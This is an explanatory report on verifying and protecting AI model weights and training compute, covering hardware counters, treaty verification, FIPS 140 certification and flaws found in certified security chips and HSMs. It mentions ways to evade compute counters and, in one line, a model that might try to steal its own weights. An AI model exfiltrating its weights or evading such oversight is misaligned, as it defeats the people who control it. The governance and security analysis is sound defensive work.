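A TEE can establish which model is running by measuring the weight file, just as it measures a program. Petrie and Aarne mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using TEEs to build a credible record of how a model was trained. Software of this kind is the fastest way to produce such a record, but the record is only as trustworthy as the TEE it relies on.

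### Counting operations across many chips

Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model may be. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design would have the hardware produce that figure. The guarantee processor, which shares the accelerator's tamper-responding enclosure, monitors the data and instructions going in and out, so it can count the operations. It signs the result with a private key that the enclosure erases if anyone breaks in.

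Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but achieving 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days, with each accelerator performing about 10<sup>21</sup>. The guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages, add up their counts and issue one signed statement that the total is below an agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues stress that the statement need not reveal the exact total or anything about the method, both of which some companies regard as trade secrets.

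A simple counter would be easy to evade, because a developer could stop at 90% of the limit, move the checkpoint to another cluster and start again from zero. The running total therefore has to travel with the weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could encrypt weights before releasing them, so that only specific other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. If the total were in the same encrypted package, the next cluster would have to continue the count. The encryption is also a strong protection against theft, so one mechanism could serve both the developer and the verifier.

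Some problems would remain even without tampering. Distillation gives a small model much of the benefit of a larger model's compute, so the rules would have to specify whether that compute counts toward the small model's total. Any fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If they triple effective compute in a year, 10<sup>26</sup> operations will then achieve what 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> achieve now. The counters cover only the chips that have them, so a verifier also needs a reliable register of chips.

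Petrie and Aarne considered adding a guarantee processor to existing machines through a spare expansion slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory. They note that Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks this, because it stops other devices from reading that memory directly. The same feature protects the weights from theft, and Nvidia would probably have to change it before an inspector could use a guarantee processor alongside it.

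No complete flexHEG device exists. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### Checking compliance between governments

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from Oxford, is the most thorough treatment of the problem between states. Its 27 authors include Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies how governments could halt or limit dangerous AI development.

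They deliberately assume that verification will be hard. In their scenario, developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. They conclude that countries could verify some agreements today, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. Countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to check, because the devices move around and governments will not let rivals examine them.

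One of their schemes requires no new accelerators. Each country would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in its data centres. They would also build a shared data centre that all of them had checked, where they could run computations without revealing the contents to one another.

For example, the devices could record a fingerprint of each piece of work as it passes through the network. Inspectors would later choose pieces at random, and the host country would send the full data for those pieces to the shared data centre. The computers there would repeat the work and report only whether it matched both the fingerprint and the country's description. If a country lied about 1% of its work, checking 300 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

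The sample has to come from all the work, but a secret data centre would have no devices in it, so its work would be missed. Harack and colleagues expect governments to look for such sites by their own means, such as watching for large purchases of chips and new power supplies. This approach seems workable for sites with 100,000 accelerators, but much less so if developers can train across many small sites.

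This scheme looks like a better starting point than flexHEG for an agreement in the next few years. Engineers from rival countries can take apart a simple recording device far more easily than a modern GPU, and the shared data centre has to be secure in only one place. FlexHEG could block forbidden work as well as detect it, but only once manufacturers have built it into most of the world's frontier chips.

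### Who would hold the root keys

The manufacturer of today's chips holds the root key, which certifies all the other keys. This suits an American company that runs its models on American hardware, but it would not suit a treaty between the United States and China. If Nvidia held the root key, Chinese officials would have to consider that Washington could compel the company to certify fake chips, whose reports could contain anything. This would let the United States cheat in a way that China could not. If a Chinese manufacturer held the key, China would have that advantage instead.

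The two governments could require that both of them sign every chip's certificate. Neither could then pass off a fake chip alone, but either could block the other's new hardware by refusing to sign. With larger groups, the choice of quorum matters as much as it does in a key ceremony. If any three of five states could approve a rule change, three allies could impose one on the other two.

Control of updates may be even more sensitive than control of certificates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its accelerator unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. They would let the parties choose who approves updates and rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Under a quorum, member states could shut down a country's AI data centres within three months by withholding approval. No major power is likely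 to accept that for computers its economy or army depends on. Petrie and colleagues list workloads that the rules would irrevocably allow. This would help, but the parties would still have to agree on the list.

Another possibility is to have no root key. Each device could generate its own key during manufacture, with inspectors from both sides present, and each government could add the matching public key to its own register. At 32 bytes per key, a register of a million chips would be 32 MB. Nobody could add a fake chip by stealing a root key. The inspectors would have a large job, but only a few factories make the world's leading AI chips.

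A register would show that a key belonged to a genuine chip when the chip left the factory. It would not stop the owner from extracting the key afterwards, which TEE.fail demonstrated on a commercial server using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Rival governments would therefore still need enclosures that can withstand attack by a state, or inspectors who stay in the building with the chips.

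## Independent testing, certificates and updates

A developer that buys an HSM or a tamper-responding enclosure can rarely test it properly, since that means drilling into expensive hardware and reading code that the maker keeps secret. The developer has to rely on someone else's test. For cryptographic modules, a commercial laboratory does the testing and two governments check its work.

The United States and Canada announced this arrangement, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, in July 1995. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, without common requirements. Any future certificate for hardware that holds model weights would probably work much like the program's.

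### From the vendor to the certificate

1. The vendor picks an accredited laboratory and pays it. Lawlor (2025), a speaker from a testing laboratory, counted 23 of them worldwide.
2. The laboratory tests the module. For each requirement, the test standard gives a statement that must be true, the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must make. The module's algorithms also have to give the right answers to a set of known problems.
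3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme and pays the government's fee. The report then waits for a reviewer.
4. The reviewers read the report and send comments, and the laboratory answers them, going back to the vendor where necessary.
5. Once the reviewers have no more comments, the programme publishes a certificate, normally valid for five years.

The testing in step 2 can take years. NIST's *IUT List* covers modules that laboratories are still testing, and one family of Cisco wireless access points had been on it for more than two years.

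The government's fee is a small part of the cost of certification. In 2026, NIST charges $17,500 to review a new FIPS Level 3 module and $19,000 for Level 4. In *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, the market analyst Menting (2025) estimated that certification could easily cost an HSM vendor $200,000 or more, including the laboratory and consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. That cost would be minor for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but the delay could be a serious problem.

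Certificates can come with caveats that buyers should read. NIST has certified the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for the programming language Go, at FIPS Level 1 until 12 November 2031. A caveat on the certificate excludes any assurance about the strength of keys that users load from outside the module. The same limit applies to a master key that a developer generates elsewhere and loads into a certified HSM.

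### Who pays the tester

Vendors choose the laboratory that tests their product, so a laboratory known for finding problems may lose business to a less strict one. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson criticised certification in banking on these grounds in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). This incentive can weaken testing even if no laboratory cheats, because a laboratory can stop looking for problems once the product has passed every required check.

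The main defence is that government reviewers check the laboratory's work and can punish poor work. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes the controls. Each tester has to pass an exam of about 100 questions and retake it every four years. Assessors visit the laboratory, and they may give a new one a sample module to test. NIST also gives penalty points: one for basic errors of procedure, two or three for poor-quality reports, and five when a module turns out to have a security flaw or the submission deliberately misrepresents it. If a laboratory collects 12 points in two years, NIST recommends suspending its accreditation.

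These controls probably work better against careless reports than against lenient tests. The reviewers work from documents, so they can see that a page is missing, but the account of a half-hearted attempt to defeat a sensor may read exactly like that of a thorough one. The penalty for a missed flaw applies only if somebody finds the flaw, and a laboratory with two such cases in two years would have 10 points, which is still too few for suspension.

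Outsiders who report a flaw also have to deal with the laboratory's interests. NIST removes sensitive details from a credible report and forwards it to the laboratory that tested the module, which assesses its merit. If the problem seems real, NIST and the laboratory confirm it together, and NIST also investigates how the laboratory tests. It makes sense to ask the laboratory, which knows the device best, but it also has the most to lose if it missed something.

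The programme could check the laboratories more directly by picking one module in 20 at random and having a second laboratory, chosen without the vendor's involvement, retest it from scratch. If each retest cost $100,000, a levy of $5,000 on every module would pay for it. That is less than a third of the current Level 3 fee. The retests would give the public an estimate, which it does not have now, of how much the first laboratory tends to miss.

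### What happened to the two-year queue

Government rechecking is the best answer to the incentive problem, but it has also been the bottleneck. Lawlor put the programme's staff at about 15 people. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process, reports in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* that average government waits under FIPS 140-3 rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days in May 2024. Only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard by then.

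In 2024, the programme responded with interim validations. A vendor that had submitted its module before January 2024 could accept a certificate valid for two years instead of five, and extend it later with a further submission. Corsec reported that the programme planned to "trust but verify" the laboratories' work. This was a sensible emergency measure, because agencies would otherwise have had almost nothing to buy under the new standard. But it relaxed the check meant to offset vendors choosing their own testers, so an interim certificate is weaker evidence than a full one. Certificates from the first batch, issued in June 2024, expired in June 2026 unless the vendor had extended them.

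Menting wrote in July 2025 that modules were still waiting close to two years for review to begin. The website sec-certs keeps dated copies of NIST's list of modules in process, which show how long individual modules took. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) security engine shows a 329-day wait followed by a 48-day review. An Intel module on the same site had a shorter wait, followed by 91 days of review and comments.

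| Date | Wait | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 647 days | Average government wait, FIPS 140-3 |
| May 2024 | 728 days | The same average |
| July 2025 | Close to two years | Menting's figure for the wait before review |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 329 days | The AWS module, before review |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 250 days | The Intel module, before review |
| 30 November 2026 | 33 days or less so far | Nine of the 13 named modules still waiting for review |

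On 30 November 2026, NIST had 181 modules in process and named 172 of them. Of the named modules, 69 were in review, and all 69 had entered review since 30 July. Only 13 were waiting for review, including four SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025. NIST does not explain why those four have waited, but a module cannot enter review until its laboratory has paid the fee.

The two-year queue therefore seems to have gone. Of the 172 modules, 65 were not waiting for the government, because laboratories had 52 back with comments to answer and another 13 were awaiting resubmission. The comments are mild evidence that reviewers do more than approve reports without scrutiny, although many may concern paperwork rather than security.

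NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, an overview of the scheme, says that interim validations have sped up the work and that automated processing of reports in a standard format should reduce the backlog. NIST has also been building tools to automate more of the review. A draft guide to that project says reviewers had struggled to keep up with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Automation should help most with algorithm tests, where a computer can compare answers, but it will do little for physical tests, such as those in which a person attacks an enclosure with a drill.

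The list includes many of the HSMs that a developer might use to protect weights. AWS had three entries for the HSM behind its key management service, and the Thales Luna K7 and Entrust nShield 5s were both in review. IBM had two versions of its 4770 card on the list, one named after the CCA, the command software that Clayton and Bond attacked. Judging by the name, IBM now submits the card with that software included, which would address their complaint about the 4758's certificate.

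### A fix can take a module outside its certificate

Suppose a vendor releases firmware that corrects a flaw in an HSM, but the HSM's certificate covers only the old version. NIST tells US agencies to treat unvalidated cryptography as no protection, as if the data were in plaintext. An agency that installs the fix is therefore formally treated as having no protection, while one that keeps the flawed firmware stays compliant.

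The programme eases this with cheaper and narrower reviews for small changes. These are the 2026 fees.

| Change to a validated module | Government fee |
|---|---|
| Fixing a publicly listed vulnerability | $2,500 |
| A change that does not affect security | $2,500 |
| A change to the physical enclosure | $2,500 |
| A larger update | $5,500 |
| A full new submission at FIPS Level 3 | $17,500 |

The low fee for vulnerability fixes is a good rule, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. NIST's public list covers only full submissions and larger updates, so it doesn't show how long a vendor waits for approval of a security fix, which is the figure a buyer would most like to know.

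Even without emergencies, vendors' certification work never ends. Menting found in July 2025 that only three HSM vendors had FIPS 140-3 certificates: Thales, Marvell and Entrust. All three had HSMs back on the list in November 2026. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go software module had been in review since 4 December 2025 without any comments reaching its maintainers, who were already preparing version 1.26.0 for submission.

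A private AI developer has more freedom than an agency to install a security fix before the updated HSM is certified. It should nearly always do so, because a known flaw is a bigger risk than a gap in certification. However, installing the fix could breach contracts that promise validated cryptography to government customers, so it would be better to negotiate an exception for security fixes in advance.

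A module's certificate may not cover its update mechanism. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* points out that many validated modules depend on start-up and update code outside the module boundary. Its author, Ryan Hurst, advises a firmware security company, so he has a stake in the subject, but anyone can confirm the point from the published security policies. HSM firmware is rarely public, and makers often encrypt it, so customers cannot inspect it. Hurst suggests asking the vendor which parts of an incoming update the device authenticates before any code processes them. A developer spending millions on HSMs is in a good position to insist on an answer.

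### The end of FIPS 140-2

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). US and Canadian agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but may not put them in new ones. NIST advises agencies to keep their old modules until replacements are available. Unlike a historical certificate, a revoked one no longer counts as evidence of compliance at all.

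An HSM does not become easier to break into when its certificate becomes historical, but buyers can rely on the certificate with less confidence because nobody has checked the module against the latest guidance. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records 22 revisions to that guidance in the first five years of FIPS 140-3. One of the 2025 additions covers when a laboratory can reuse evidence from earlier physical tests, which should help a vendor that changes its firmware but keeps the same enclosure.

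When a developer protecting model weights expands to a second data centre, an HSM model that was acceptable at the first may not be acceptable in a new government system there. The developer could then be running two HSM models with different firmware and export rules.

### Changing the algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most digital signatures and key exchanges on the internet rely on. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing them. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate both methods at every approved key size after 2030. Deprecated methods can still be used, but at the user's risk.

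The post-quantum replacements, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, have been official standards since August 2024, but validated products have been slow to follow. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) searched the 854 records in his database of FIPS 140-3 certificates and found 23 that cover either algorithm. Seventeen are for software and six for HSMs, and only 14 of the 23 cover signatures. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released its implementations of the algorithms in April 2025 and got a certificate for them about 19 months later. Vendors that build on OpenSSL then have to test and ship it in their own products.

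On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

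A module finished today would get its certificate in July 2028 if validation took as long as OpenSSL's. So a company that wants validated post-quantum cryptography by June 2027 has to choose a module that is already validated or nearly through review. A private company can also decide not to wait for validation, which seems right if the alternative is a method with a known weakness. A good compromise is a hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST has confirmed a way to validate such combinations under FIPS 140.

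Developers should first change how the key service sends data keys to servers. It encrypts each data key with the server's temporary public key, so a thief who recorded the message and also had a copy of the encrypted weights could read both if the public-key method failed years later. Quantum computers threaten the encryption of the weight file much less, because developers normally use a symmetric method, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Outsiders can't yet say whether the weaknesses that the two companies found are limited to public-key methods.

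Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because a forged signature is useful only while people still accept the old method. But chip makers fix some keys in the hardware during manufacture. An accelerator bought in 2027 that can check firmware signatures only by the old method may be limited to it for its whole working life, so developers should ask about this before they buy.

### Certifying the parts that stay still

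An HSM vendor may change its firmware a few times a year. AI developers release new models every few months, and they change the software that runs them far more often. If a developer made ten such changes a day, it would have made 3,770 during the 377 days that the AWS module spent on NIST's list, and any certificate for the whole system would have described a version no longer in use.

The obvious solution is to certify only the parts that rarely change, such as the HSM, the encryptors on network links and eventually the enclosure. An HSM's certificate does not lapse when its owner loads a new key, because the key is data rather than part of the device. Likewise, the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose could be certified once and loaded with a new model every few months, as long as every model ran on the same fixed set of operations. A model that needed a new operation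 would require changing the chip and repeating the certification.

Certifying the first large accelerator would also be slow, because laboratories that normally test HSMs and encryption software would have to work out how to test it. The manual allows NIST to charge extra for modules that use new technology or are unusually complex. A developer should start talking to a laboratory while the module is still a design, since discovering a requirement after the chip is finished could add years to the process.

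Certifying a hardware security module covers little of what protects model weights today. NIST does not let a product call itself validated just because it contains a validated module, and it gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. The module's certificate therefore does not cover the server that receives the data key or the list of people who can change the release policy.

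Testing the whole system continuously would cover those parts. If a change opens a security hole at a random point in the year, an annual test capable of detecting it will find it after about six months on average. An equally capable monthly test would find it after about two weeks, and a daily automated check after about 12 hours. Checks such as whether an account can read the weight storage are easy to automate and should run daily. Finding a subtle flaw in the key service requires skilled testers and much more time.

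Most of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed bypass the HSM, so a developer that can afford only certification or continuous testing should choose continuous testing. Certificates are most useful for equipment that the developer buys from others and cannot open. Anyone can also look up a certificate, whereas companies usually keep the results of continuous testing to themselves.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

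Outsiders have assessed the security of frontier developers, but little information about these assessments is public. The reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 became known through a newspaper, and no register lets customers look up their date, scope or method.

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for assessing AI companies seventh in importance among AI security priorities. The agenda calls for repeatable procedures that test what a company has built instead of just reading its documents. It also calls for studies of whether assessments work, including whether two assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. It would be useful to study the same questions for FIPS 140, under which more than 5,000 certificates have been issued.

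To protect auditors' independence, Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating them, separating audits from paid advice and giving governments the power to make spot checks. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put similar limits on financial auditors after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, as three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could benefit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the agenda for signs of influence. The recommendations still seem right, and the ones about independence would constrain Irregular too.

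Gekker and colleagues also want better specifications for red-teaming, in which a company hires a team to attack its defences. Commercial teams can imitate criminals, but none can fully imitate a top-priority operation by a powerful state, so the researchers suggest giving testers a head start, such as an insider's login, access to the building and knowledge of the system's design. This is sensible because a state could probably get those things anyway. The test then shows whether the remaining defences hold, and the developer fixes what fails and has the team try again.

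One proposed model for continuous assessment is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full time at every operating reactor. AI companies have started something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

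These organisations mostly study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. That expertise is very useful for spotting a model that might try to steal its own weights, but it doesn't cover tamper sensors, key ceremonies or bribed technicians. Customers should not treat an embedded evaluator's presence as assurance about weight security unless the published scope includes it.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware, runs a more specialised scheme for firmware called S.A.F.E. A device maker hires a reviewer from an approved list, who examines the firmware and issues a short signed report that identifies the exact version by its hash. The maker still pays the reviewer, so the incentive problem remains, but reviewers look for flaws in the code itself. A developer's key service could also compare the hash with the firmware measurement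 in an accelerator's attestation report, and refuse to send the data key to any machine running unreviewed firmware.

Developers could extend their existing arrangements to the rest of the system by adding a security specialist to the embedded evaluators. The specialist could be allowed to ask who can obtain a data key and to check the answer against the key service's logs. The specialist could also publish when testers last tried to steal the weights, what access they started with and how many serious problems were still open after 30 days.

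## Flaws found in certified devices

Laboratories have sometimes certified devices that had serious flaws, and the five cases below are among the best known.

| Device | Certificate | What was wrong | Time unnoticed | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted USB drives (2010) | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | The same message unlocked every drive of a type | Not public | SySS, a German security company | One recall, software updates |
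| Infineon chips: ROCA (2017) | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+ | RSA keys followed a hidden pattern | At least five years | Masaryk University, Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University | Software updates and new keys, including 494,000 Estonian identity cards |
| STMicroelectronics security chip: TPM-Fail (2019) | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 4+ | Signing time depended on a secret number | About a year after its 2018 certificate | Researchers at three universities | A new version of the chip |
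| An HSM from an unnamed vendor (2019) | Not public | 14 vulnerabilities, some allowing remote takeover | Not public | Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets | Fixes by the vendor |
| Infineon chips: EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria, at or near the top grade for vulnerability analysis | Signing time depended on a secret number | 14 years | Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company | A new software library, but most chips already in use cannot receive it |

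The costs of these repairs don't seem to be public, so the last column lists the work involved. Famous failures help explain why laboratories miss flaws, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Encrypted USB drives

The drives that SySS examined had strong encryption, which held up, but their login was weak. The owner typed a password into a program on the PC, and the program sent the drive a message to unlock it. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, this message was the same after every successful login, whatever the password. Anyone who could send it could read the data.

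Some of the affected USB drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates, but Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) mentions other affected models from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston that had none. The claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* that all the affected drives were certified at that level is therefore too broad. Kingston recalled three ranges of drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates and attributed the flaw to the program running on the PC, not the device.

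The flaw seems to have been inside the tested boundary but missed by the tests, although it was outside the boundary if the vendors were right. The drive is responsible for deciding whom to let in, and these drives accepted a message that did not show whether the user knew the password. A tester who compared the messages for two different passwords would have noticed. Vendors can define the boundary narrowly. For example, NIST's *Certificate #929* covers only the "core component" of a Kingston USB drive, which may or may not be one of the recalled models.

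The flaw is another reason to encrypt each shipment of weights separately and to treat the drive's own lock as only a second layer.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

An RSA private key comes from two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the method is safe as long as nobody can recover the primes from it. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a widely used Infineon software library generated its primes in a pattern, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been.

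An attacker needed only the public key, which owners share freely. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University laboratory involved, estimated the attack's computing cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012.

Every one of these keys worked properly, so no test of a single key would have revealed the problem. University researchers found the pattern by comparing a large number of keys from smart cards, without taking a chip apart. Some chip certificates list the library by version number, so it was inside the certification boundary. Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators compared keys in bulk and missed the pattern, or never made the comparison.

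The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. ERR News' *RIA* reports that Estonia's information system authority learned of it on 30 August, almost seven months after Infineon. Municipal elections with online voting were then weeks away, and the flaw affected about 800,000 identity cards, belonging to more than half the population.

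Estonia could have found out earlier from an Austrian incident report that had gone to all EU members on 20 June. The report named two affected products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) later traced the certificates connected to those products and found more than a hundred others, but not the Estonian card, which used a different certified chip containing the same library. An expert could have connected the card to the report, but only by searching for the library instead of the products.

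Switching the cards off at once was not practical either, because some public and private services accepted no other form of login (Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*). Estonia developed an update that let people renew their cards remotely, and in early November it suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. About 330,000 cards had the update by 8 December, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). By the end of March 2018, 494,000 cards had it, or 95% of those used electronically, and the state revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others (RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018)). RIA knew of no misuse.

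CRoCS counted about 760,000 vulnerable keys in October 2017, which is coincidentally about the number of cards Estonia suspended. The laboratory thought the true number of vulnerable keys could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. According to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), Estonia's cards were a negligible share of the worldwide problem.

In a separate Estonian case, the card manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chips, against the rules, and the police cancelled the certificates of nearly 12,500 cards (ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*). No test of the chips could have detected this, but a witnessed key ceremony might have prevented it.

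### TPM-Fail

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, found in most modern PCs, that stores keys and signs with them. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long TPMs took to sign. On a chip from STMicroelectronics, and on an Intel version that runs as firmware, the time varied slightly with a random number that has to stay secret. Each signature revealed very little, but the team could calculate the private key from enough of them. This took about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes on the STMicroelectronics chip, and 1,248 signatures and four minutes on Intel's firmware.

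The team also recovered a key from a server over a local network in about five hours. Their conclusion calls this a remote attack on a certified device, but their results report it only for Intel's firmware. They attacked the certified STMicroelectronics chip from the computer that contained it. That is still a serious failure, since a TPM is supposed to protect its keys even from someone who controls the computer.

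The flaw in the STMicroelectronics chip is the clearest example of one that testing covered but missed. The chip had passed an evaluation against requirements that explicitly included timing attacks, which researchers had known about since the 1990s.

The repairs were fairly quick. STMicroelectronics learned of the problem in May 2019, and by 12 September the researchers had confirmed that a new version resisted their attacks. Intel heard in February and released a firmware update in November. Intel told the researchers that its TPM had been using an outdated version of its cryptographic library, which suggests that a newer version was already safer.

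### The HSM that Ledger's researchers took over

Ledger's security team found 14 vulnerabilities in one HSM model during an audit and worked with the vendor to fix them, according to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019). Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana presented the work in France in June 2019 (Loeb, *Researchers Discover Way to Hack Hardware Security Module*, 2019) and in the United States that August.

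A conference abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* describes attacks that let someone without a login take full control of an HSM remotely and retrieve all its secrets, including the administrators' credentials. The researchers also found a mistake in how the HSM checked signatures on new firmware, which let them install altered firmware with a backdoor that survived a later update.

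This is worse than the command-interface attacks described earlier, in which an insider combined permitted commands. HSMs also have operating systems and programming errors, and some lack the protections against software attacks that PCs routinely have. If such an HSM held the master key for a model's weights, the intruder could open every encrypted copy of the weights. Installing the vendor's fix might not remove an intruder who was already inside.

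The abstract does not name the vendor, describing its products only as common in major banks and large cloud companies, so a reader cannot look up the certificate and check what the laboratory tested. Firmware loading is a security function, so a FIPS validation should cover it, at least where the vendor puts it inside the module boundary. But a laboratory that tried one genuine and one damaged firmware file could easily have approved a check that failed only against a carefully constructed forgery.

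### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) reported another timing flaw in Infineon's library, in the code for elliptic-curve signatures. The time one step took varied slightly with a secret number. Infineon had added a random value to disguise the number, but the value was too small. An attacker had to open the device, hold a probe above the chip for a few minutes while it signed, and then analyse the recordings for between an hour and a day. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a popular key for logging in to websites.

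Roche writes that the flaw survived 14 years and "about 80" of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations. His chart of Infineon's chips lists 77 evaluations and his appendix lists 83, which support that figure. The earliest certificates date from 2010, which supports the 14 years. Roche confirmed the attack on two products and found strong signs of the flaw in two more. He suspected that every chip using the library was affected, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied.

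Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the change in May 2024, less than three weeks after Roche's warning. Owners cannot update older YubiKeys or most other devices that contain the affected chips. Infineon corrected its library, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had to recertify some products with updated software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports. Roche still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because an attacker needs physical access to the key and using a vulnerable YubiKey is much safer than using none.

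In 2017, CRoCS suggested elliptic-curve keys as one way around ROCA, having found no fault in how the chips generated them. The advice was reasonable, but it moved users to another part of the same company's library, which already contained a different flaw.

### How 80 evaluations can miss one flaw

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 2%. Either the chance per evaluation was far smaller than 5% or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both.

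Laboratories look mainly for known types of attack. Roche could find no earlier published attack of this kind on the algorithm Infineon used, and some experts had considered it safe. He also needed more than two years, with long breaks, and gave up in the summer of 2023 before returning to the problem. An evaluator working to a deadline for a fee could not easily do the same.

The evaluations also built on each other. A company that puts a certified chip in its product normally has to show only that it uses the chip as instructed, and the evaluators do not examine the chip again. This saves a lot of money, but a mistake in the first evaluation can pass into every later one.

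Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes other gaps, drawing on public records and work as a Common Criteria evaluator between 2019 and 2021. Evaluators in the US scheme search public sources for known vulnerabilities, then check whether any apply. They assume an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. The method includes no procedure for finding unknown flaws, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The search can also miss an old library that the vendor never mentioned, so evaluators could overlook a problem like Intel's.

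The requirements that are hardest to test get the least thorough testing. Patel explains that evaluators test each requirement separately, so nobody may check how two features work together. Some tests need a special version of the product. For example, an evaluator cannot make a sealed device's random number generator fail on demand. The certificate does not show which requirements were tested thoroughly and which only nominally. Vulnerability analysis is the area where Patel has the least first-hand experience, and Patel saw only one laboratory under one national scheme, so this account is better evidence of how flaws get through than of how often they do.

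A flaw can also arise from the way one certified product uses another. In 2019, researchers recovered keys from a certified smart card through a group of timing flaws called Minerva. The card used another company's certified library, which offered secure functions and faster ones without the same protection. The library behaved as documented, but Janovsky and colleagues report that the card's maker probably chose the fast functions by mistake.

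### What studies of thousands of certificates found

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University downloads public certification documents and compares them with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active, and found 362 products (about 7%) with at least one known vulnerability.

The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product name in the database. More than half of those had a known vulnerability, but that probably overstates the general rate, since a product is more likely to be in the database if somebody has found a flaw in it. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

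About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. The vendor may have fixed some of them in the certified version, but the public documents usually don't list the fixes a product contains, so a buyer can't tell.

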